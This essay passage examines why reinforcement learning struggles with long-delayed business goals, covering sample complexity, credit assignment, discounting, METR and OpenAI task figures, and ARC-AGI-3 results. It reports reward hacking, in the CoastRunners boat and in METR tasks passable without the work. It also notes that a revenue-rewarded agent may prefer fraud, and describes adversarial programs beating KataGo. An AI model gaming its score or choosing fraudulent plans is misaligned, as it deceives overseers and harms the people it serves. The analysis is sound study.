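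Later work removed even the logarithm. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a guarantee that does not depend on the horizon at all, though the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, brought the number down to about

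$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^8A^3}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term is the best possible, and matches the number of episodes needed to learn to make isolated decisions with no lasting consequences. For the toy company it comes to 12,000 episodes instead of 432,000. The second term matters less as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0.05 it is over 50 billion even for ten states and three actions. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm may need far fewer episodes. So in principle, learning need not take more episodes because the horizon is long. But 12,000 companies is still a lot, and no method that starts without knowledge can do much better on the hardest problems of this size.

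### Assumptions that a real company breaks

**A small number of states that recur.** A real company is never in exactly the same situation twice, so a table of states and results would never be complete. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the horizon *H*, the number of steps in an episode, even when the total reward is limited to 1. This can happen even if the learner has a list of policies that includes the best one and can restart from useful points in the middle of an episode. In the paper's example, every state looks new, so the agent can learn only from rewards, and rewards after a restart are informative only if the agent guesses the whole remaining sequence of actions. Restart points that cover every possible next state well enough reduce the growth to an exponential in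 √*H*. Li obtained the proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro.

The founder can't see whether a customer is about to leave or a rival is running out of money. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the well-known worst case for hidden states to a combination lock. Each action except the last sets a dial, the agent can't observe whether a dial is right along the way, and the lock opens only at the end. With three options a month for 36 months, the first 35 choices have 3<sup>35</sup> possible combinations, or about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

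Companies are rarely that uninformative, since customers complain and cash runs low before a business fails. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proved that the exponential growth disappears if observations always contain some information that distinguishes the hidden states. The paper's algorithm needs a manageable number of episodes, but it can still require an impractical amount of computation.

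Zhou and colleagues note that when the rules can differ from step to step, the amount of experience needed generally has to depend somewhat on the horizon, or number of steps. In a real market, the rules also change from one company to the next, which makes old data less useful. The theory usually assumes that the rules stay fixed and that rewards arrive as numbers, but a company's founder would first have to define such a reward.

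All these results are about how many episodes are enough to learn from, but the founder has only one, so a guarantee that takes effect after 12,000 companies doesn't apply to her first.

The exponential results describe the worst problems a theorist can construct. AlphaZero's 44 million games covered a tiny fraction of all chess positions, yet it mastered chess because similar positions tend to call for similar moves, and a neural network can exploit that similarity. Business has regularities too, but nobody has measured how many there are or how strong they are, so we can't use the theory to calculate how much experience a system would need to run a company. The theory does show that the shortage of ventures to learn from is a stronger objection to deep learning than the length of each venture.

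### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can learn from less real experience if it learns a world model and practises inside it. The agent first acts in the real environment and records what happens. A network learns from these records to predict the next state and reward, and the agent uses the predictions to improve its policy. It then returns to the real environment with the improved policy and collects new records to correct the model. A few hours of real experience can supply a great deal of practice this way, much as a founder can think through ten versions of a negotiation after sitting through one.

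Two families of systems, EfficientZero and Dreamer, have gone furthest in reducing the experience needed to learn games. EfficientZero (2021) builds on AlphaZero's search but learns the consequences of its actions instead of being given the rules. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games, its median score was slightly above that of human testers. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system had practised for about 38 days per game. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of preparatory steps, without any human examples. In 2025, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in a small share of attempts without ever practising in the game. It learned only from recordings of people playing and practised inside its own model of the game.

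These results seriously weaken the claim that deep learning always needs millions of trials. Chu and colleagues also conclude that practice in a learned model can match or beat learning without one in Atari, Minecraft and the control of simulated bodies. But two hours of an Atari game contain about 100,000 decisions, all under the same rules, while the founder may make a dozen important decisions in a year. A world model can learn more from the same records, but it can't learn the effect of a price rise if the price never changed in those records.

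Chu and colleagues also distinguish a model that can simulate several steps ahead from one that revises itself when its predictions fail. A company needs a model that revises itself, but the Atari results are mostly evidence that models can simulate ahead.

An agent could also practise on short tasks, in the hope that the skill carries over to long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this property as doing better at distant goals after training only on nearby ones. It also points out that the need for long episodes of data already rules out reinforcement learning for some uses in health care and robotics. An agent trained on short tasks might practise winning one customer or passing one safety test, which takes weeks, and never need to practise three years of business. But its mistakes might pile up when it strings those pieces together.

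### Other people's experience

Language models instead start by learning from text. A founder who has never run a company still knows that customers dislike surprise charges and that a profitable business can run out of cash. She learned this from other people, and much of it is written down. A network that learns to predict billions of pages of text picks up much of the same knowledge, because a model that has captured how companies go bankrupt can better predict the next sentence of a bankruptcy report. Developers call this stage pretraining. For the sensor company, it provides the starting knowledge that human games provided for AlphaStar.

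Pretraining also lets a model learn from very few examples during use. Today's language models routinely use a new term after one definition, which Marcus had said the networks of 2018 could not do. If the founder tells an agent that "a ghost account" means a restaurant that orders once and never replies again, the agent can immediately find the ghost accounts in her records. The model's weights do not change. Instead, the definition is added to its context window, the text it takes as input, and affects every prediction that follows. This is called in-context learning, and it can work from a single example because pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs to interpret that example.

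It is less clear how well this works when pretraining offers little help. ARC-AGI-3 tests that by comparing how many actions people and AI systems need in unfamiliar games.

Pretraining mostly moves the need for data to an earlier stage rather than removing it. A person who read for eight hours a day for 80 years would get through about 3.5 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions. By that measure, deep learning needs as much data as Marcus thought. But the developer only has to do this training once, and the same model can then help with sensors, restaurants and contract law. The text also draws on failed ventures that other people have already paid for. A founder deciding whether to use an AI agent is concerned with how much new experience it needs in her company, and pretraining has reduced that enormously.

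Training on existing data can't supply experience that nobody wrote down. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* argues that any fixed collection of data is incomplete and starts to go out of date as soon as it is collected. Its example is a virtual assistant trained on old conversations, which would have no information about new products or events. Web search now fixes much of that problem, but it helps less with facts that were never public.

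Strategic decisions are probably among the worst-recorded parts of human experience. Programmers publish their code with the tests it passed, and a chess database contains every move and the result. A company's minutes and negotiations are usually private, and the options it rejected often go unrecorded. Founders who succeed write more books than those who fail, and they explain their decisions after learning the outcome. A language model trained on such accounts may learn which explanations people find convincing more reliably than which strategies work.

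The amount of text can also overstate the amount of evidence, since a thousand articles about one company are still evidence from one company. Similarly, an agent can rehearse a price rise a million times with a language model playing the customers, but every run draws on the same written experience. Text should therefore be most useful for learning about large effects that many people have noticed, such as the danger of running out of cash. To learn whether distributors raise survival by five points, an agent would still need about 3,200 comparable companies, or reliable records of them.

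## Late results and goals without a score

Records of 3,200 companies could show whether using distributors makes a company more likely to survive, but not which of a founder's thousands of decisions saved a particular company. Working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure is called the credit assignment problem.

### Sharing out the credit

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning gives every action the same share. After each episode, it moves the weights θ in the direction

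$$G\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

where *G* is the episode's total reward and π<sub>θ</sub>(*A<sub>t</sub>* | *S<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step *t*. After a win (*G* = 1), every action in the game becomes slightly more probable in its state. After a loss (*G* = −1), every action becomes slightly less probable. A careless move in a won game gets as much encouragement as the move that won it. The method still works over many games, because careless moves turn up more often in losses.

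Learning from the final result alone takes more games as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the founder of the sensor company makes *N* decisions, each of which independently raises or lowers the final profit by $1,000, and she sees only the total. Choosing well on one decision makes a difference of $2,000, but the other decisions make the total vary by about √*N* thousand dollars. By the same statistical standard as in the distributor example, she would need about 8*N* runs of the company to detect that difference, or 8,000 runs for a thousand decisions. She could use the same runs to evaluate every decision. If she could see what each decision earned separately, she would need only one run.

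Learned value estimates can get closer to that. Instead of waiting for the final result, the learner estimates the expected return *V* from each state and credits an action with the change in that estimate:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

If the company's estimated chance of survival is 60% before the founder signs a supply contract and 45% afterwards, the contract gets a score of −0.15 immediately, perhaps two years before it does any visible damage. With γ = 1, these changes in the estimate add up to the final return minus the first estimate, so the method divides that difference among the decisions and chance events along the way.

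This division of credit is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. AlphaZero learned from 44 million finished games to estimate the value of a chess position. An agent running the sensor company has no such record of similar companies whose outcomes are known, and a wrong estimate would lead it to blame the wrong decision.

### Ignoring the distant future

Discounting makes credit assignment easier because distant rewards hardly count. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, each step is one day, and a $5,000 safety certificate would win a $100,000 hotel contract 1,000 days later. The discounted value of the contract today is about $4, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward never buys the certificate. More training would only make the agent more likely to skip it, because discounting has changed the goal the agent is trained on.

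Raising γ fixes this but makes learning harder:

| γ per step | Value now of a reward of 1, 1,000 steps away | Variance of the return, if each step adds independent noise with variance 1 | Rounds of updates to halve an error in the value estimates, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 500 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 5,000 | 6,931 |

Raising the discount factor γ toward 1 increases the variance of the return, because the return then includes chance outcomes from many more steps. Errors in value estimates also fade more slowly, because each state's estimate depends on the next state's, and a γ close to 1 passes on nearly all of any error.

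OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five. A reward then lost half its value after a delay of about five minutes instead of 46 seconds, but five minutes is only a ninth of a typical game. Another remedy is to take fewer, larger steps. If the founder's agent made one decision a month, the hotel contract would be 33 steps away and would keep 72% of its value even at γ = 0.99. But the agent would still need a way to turn each monthly decision into the hundreds of emails and phone calls that carry it out.

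### At most one bit per episode

A result that is either a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of success is *p*, the average amount is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01, because a learner that nearly always fails learns little from failing again. AlphaZero finished about 1,350 games of chess a second, so the results could supply up to about 1,350 bits a second. An agent that works for an hour before it passes or fails gets at most one bit an hour from the result, and the sensor company supplies one bit in three years.

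AlphaZero also learned from its search at every turn, a much richer source that only exact rules made possible.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the argument about bits to language models. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive a single pass or fail. If the model learned one useful bit from each token of pretraining, it would learn 1/50,000 as much from a 50,000-token attempt as from pretraining on the same amount of text. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train these models, and that it becomes less efficient as tasks get longer.

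One reply is that some bits of information are more useful than others. Most of the bits in a page of text concern its exact wording, and a single bit about whether a plan worked may be much more useful than one of those. A model that already has a skill from pretraining may also need only a few bits to learn when to use it.

Developers can also get more than one bit out of an attempt. Intermediate rewards give credit for partial progress. For example, running 40 separate tests on a program can yield up to 40 bits, and OpenAI Five earned small rewards for actions such as collecting resources and killing opponents. But someone has to know in advance what counts as progress. Learned value estimates provide a signal at every step, but that signal mostly spreads information from earlier episodes and adds little about the current one. A grader, usually another language model that reads and scores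 the attempt, can add new information from its own pretraining. This looks like the most promising approach for business tasks, provided the grader can recognise good work.

Reinforcement learning has so far been efficient enough for rapid progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025, largely without bigger training runs. This is compatible with Ord's argument, which is about the resources needed for each bit of learning. Mathematics also has short attempts and answers that a program can check, which makes the problem less severe.

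### When a proxy replaces the goal

Often the founder won't even know whether her company succeeded. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

To reward the agent, a developer has to choose a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. For the sensor company it might be monthly revenue, since ordinary companies with higher revenue tend to be healthier. But an agent rewarded for revenue could also raise it by selling sensors below cost, or by shipping them to restaurants that will never pay.

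Suppose each plan's proxy score equals its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the agent scores 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score, then on average half of that plan's apparent advantage is error. The plan is still much better than average, so an imperfect proxy can be useful. A proxy can mislead the agent badly when a few errors are far larger than any real difference between plans. For example, fraud might triple reported revenue when no honest plan could raise it by more than a fifth. An agent that searches more thoroughly is then more likely to find a fraudulent plan and pick it.

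In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI's researchers saw a simple case in 2016 of a score that didn't match the goal. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected the score to reflect success in the race. Their system instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

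Carefully designed tests have similar gaps. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily get the score without doing the work. A founder who discovers that an agent has mishandled her company's invoices can't revise the company this way.

### Training on tasks that a program can check

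Developers have mostly dealt with the lack of a score by training models on tasks that have one, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program marks each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then subtracts the average mark for that problem from each attempt's mark. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25. Gradient descent makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every mark equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

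Researchers don't yet know whether the gains from training on checkable exercises extend to judgement, by which they mean skills such as choosing which problem to work on or recognising a weak argument. They plausibly do, since a model that learns to check its work, notice contradictions and abandon a failing approach in mathematics could do the same with a business plan. But a checkable exercise always has an answer, and its question is always the right one to work on. The training therefore doesn't reward a model for pointing out that a question is the wrong one, for example by telling a founder who wants help with a business plan that the company should sell something else.

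Tests scored by people suggest that the gains generalize only partly. METR notes that agents score lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its general index of capabilities.

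### METR's November 2026 update

METR has tried to measure this difference directly. Its January revision enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. On the revised set, the time horizon of the best models (the length of task they complete in half of their attempts) had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

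*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update METR published on 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

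In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. This tests judgement well because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure nothing of interest. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if "the bar" means a competent attempt rather than an evaluation METR would use. On that reading, models have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but don't yet save the researchers any work.

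In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task, probably the same one, in its September tests of Opus 5.5. METR (2026) describes it as a set of conceptual arguments with ratings. The tests also included a contest to train a small language model under a tight budget, where the result is easy to measure. Ratings of arguments have no such outside check, so a model's score presumably depends partly on how closely its answers reflect the raters' own views.

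The result also bears on Ord's argument. If models are worse than people at recognising a good argument, they will make poor graders for training other models to produce one. The gap might therefore close slowly, although graders and models could also improve together.

Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", and Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

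### OpenAI's figures for real research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for work that its own researchers handed to agents, which avoids the artificiality of a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

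Success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

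Code did not come out ahead of communication, so ease of checking can't be all that matters. The length of the tasks, the amount of existing software involved and the standard of success must matter too. Many different summaries of an experiment can be good enough, while one mistake in a large system can stop it from working. The figures do fit METR's for one kind of task. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts success at 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models, which is similar to METR's task of designing evaluations.

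In the same report, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. The models improved more than the table shows if staff moved on to harder work, and less if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

OpenAI's researchers also still thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. The researchers were judging their own importance, so their views deserve some scepticism. One pretraining researcher was not at all sure the advantage would last.

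### What critics say about time horizons

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into the tasks behind METR's graph but rejected the use of human time to measure their difficulty. METR's own work partly supports this objection. It found that time horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and it put one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. A time horizon therefore describes a model's performance on a particular kind of task, so a 16-hour horizon in software implies very little about how a model would handle 16 hours of sales work.

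Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. He compared extending the graph indefinitely to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting it to keep doubling.

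An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work when its results are quick to check, because the user can keep the successes and discard the failures. This doesn't work for strategic decisions, since a founder can't sign two supply contracts and keep the one that turns out well. METR publishes horizons for 80% success as well as 50%, but 99% is much harder to measure. An agent that reliable would fail about two tasks in a set of 228, so a couple of faulty tasks would hide the difference between 99% and perfection.

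Marcus's point about tools matters more for deciding whether deep learning alone is enough than for deciding whether the whole system can do the job. He must eventually be right that the trend on METR's graph will slow, as a baby's growth does, but the graph kept rising for at least the next six months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of people. He also points out that, as METR itself had noted, its tasks differ from real ones in that few require careful use of a limited resource and few penalize a single mistake. A company with six months of cash routinely faces both conditions.

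The horizons' lengths are much less certain than their growth rate. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

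The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most serious criticism of METR's graph in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, because he compares the graph with real work. He calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the graph are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

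Part of this gap comes from how Naam makes the comparison. He extrapolates the longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from a general index of AI capabilities. The human times also differ. METR's testers are skilled programmers who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave real horizons three to four times shorter than those on the graph. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a lag of six or seven months.

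Naam's other claim, that reliability on real work is growing much more slowly than the graph, is harder to answer. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to them, assuming that tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, not far behind METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% estimates are shaky because they require extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks it was fitted to, but they are close to Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have become able to finish many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

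## Acting under unfamiliar rules

METR's and OpenAI's tasks mostly involve familiar work, since language models see a great deal of software and data analysis in training. A founder often faces less familiar problems. If the sensor company starts selling to hospital pharmacies, which also keep refrigerators, what she learned from selling to restaurants may not apply. She has to find out who approves a purchase, what counts as proof of accuracy and why a friendly pharmacist never places an order.

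### Why a trained policy can fail when the rules change

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that earns a high average reward in the states it actually visits. In a simplified form, that average is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$$

where *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is the share of time the policy spends in state *s*, and *r* is the average reward for the action it takes there. A state that never comes up has *d* = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The policy can behave absurdly in such a state without losing any reward, so training does nothing to correct it.

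In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A network could learn the general rule of keeping the paddle under the ball, or it could learn thousands of associations between pixel patterns and joystick movements that all assume a paddle at one particular height. Both policies earn the same reward in the ordinary game, so the reward does not favour the general rule.

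Marcus took his Breakout example from a 2017 experiment by Ken Kansky and others at the AI company Vicarious. They trained a standard deep reinforcement learning system on the ordinary game and then tested it, without further training, on altered versions. These included the higher paddle that Marcus mentioned, an unbreakable wall in the middle, and several balls at once. The system did badly on changes that a person would adjust to within minutes. The researchers' own program, which learned rules about how objects affect each other, did much better, but they helped it by giving it the objects and their positions instead of leaving it to find them in the image.

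An opponent can also lead a system into states that it seldom visited in training. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In a study published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the second program. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of its small groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

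Self-play had not corrected this weakness because both players were versions of KataGo, and neither tended to build such rings. KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three defences: this added training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

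A rival could look for similar gaps in an agent that sets the sensor company's prices. The attackers in Go needed a copy of the program they were attacking to practise against, and few rivals would have a copy of the company's agent. The risk is greater if the company uses a model that anyone can rent.

### Togelius's argument about new games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still struggles with any game it has never seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their objections to each main approach. Reinforcement learning produces programs that play expertly in the exact scenarios they trained on, but a change of colours or positions can make them fail. Programs that plan by search are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't offer. Language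 models play unfamiliar games badly. When they do well at famous games, they often rely on a harness built for that game, and their performance drops sharply without it.

The authors regard programming, with its automatic tests, as a kind of game that language models have mastered. They propose a much harder standard for general game-playing: an AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. They argue that a system that fails at this is unlikely to cope with the real world.

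The first results from ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 supported their description of language models. By September, the best models no longer fitted that description, at least in short games.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, made ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

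Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. In the game cd82, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, then use both to copy a pattern. Each game has at least six levels. The first is the easiest and serves as a tutorial, while later ones also test whether the player can combine what it learned earlier.

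If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. In practice the official test saves money by stopping a model after five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for as long as it likes between them.

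Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a six-level game, the tutorial has a weight of 1, the next level 2, and so on up to 6, for a total of 21. A model that completes only the tutorial, at human speed, therefore scores 1/21, or 4.8%.

The human figures come from members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people finished the game they were playing in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the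 average tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves.

### From below 1% to understanding the failures

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. A model would score about 0.5% if it played ten six-level games and completed only the tutorial of one, at human speed. These scores use a baseline revised in April, which compares models with the median player among those who completed each level. The original baseline was the second-best player, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every model scored below 1% against that baseline too.

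Researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games and then built a harness around Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. The model could therefore read the grid well enough to play, and perception was not the main problem. But the designers' strategies helped only in games they happened to fit, and in another game the score stayed at 0%.

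ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another affected the paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

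Models sometimes won a level while misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves, playing as if a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking targets and never recovered. Similarly, a founder whose first ten customers are friends of friends may credit her website for the sales and spend the company's savings improving it.

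Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to another. The foundation had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get explanations from it, so the finding about GPT-5.5 is less certain.

### What the models could remember

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics, so the company looked at what the official harness kept between moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

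OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game again at every move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

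This limits what we can conclude from the 160 earlier runs. A model that can't see why it made a move will struggle to learn from the result, so the harness may have caused some of the failures to carry lessons forward. Missing memory doesn't explain all of them, though, because in the teleporting example Opus 4.7 carried a wrong theory from one level to the next.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the test, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and developers report both the settings and the cost. People taking the test also remember their earlier thoughts.

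Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July without these settings. In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with and without them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because the model needed less computation to finish the games.

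Other developers soon followed. For the last three models below, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapter that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
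| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed in one run with the adapter. The model used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average in that run, so it wasn't trying everything until something worked.

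In its reasoning, the model described each game compactly, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track the state. Opus 5 had earlier written equations for reflections. This doesn't fully support either side of the argument about symbolic AI, because the models did better when they wrote explicit rules, as Marcus might have expected, but nobody had to build a symbolic component into them.

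### Why the scores rose

A general ability to learn new rules would produce these scores, but so might a lot of practice on similar games or a better memory.

Memory explains much of the difference between two runs of the same model, but not the improvement from one model to the next. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. Some earlier models may still have been more capable than their official scores suggest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness made by Nvidia.

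TNW also points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the compacted history probably accounted for much of the score. Alternatively, the games may have become routine for the model, since people who play a supposedly strange game well without stopping to think have usually played something like it before.

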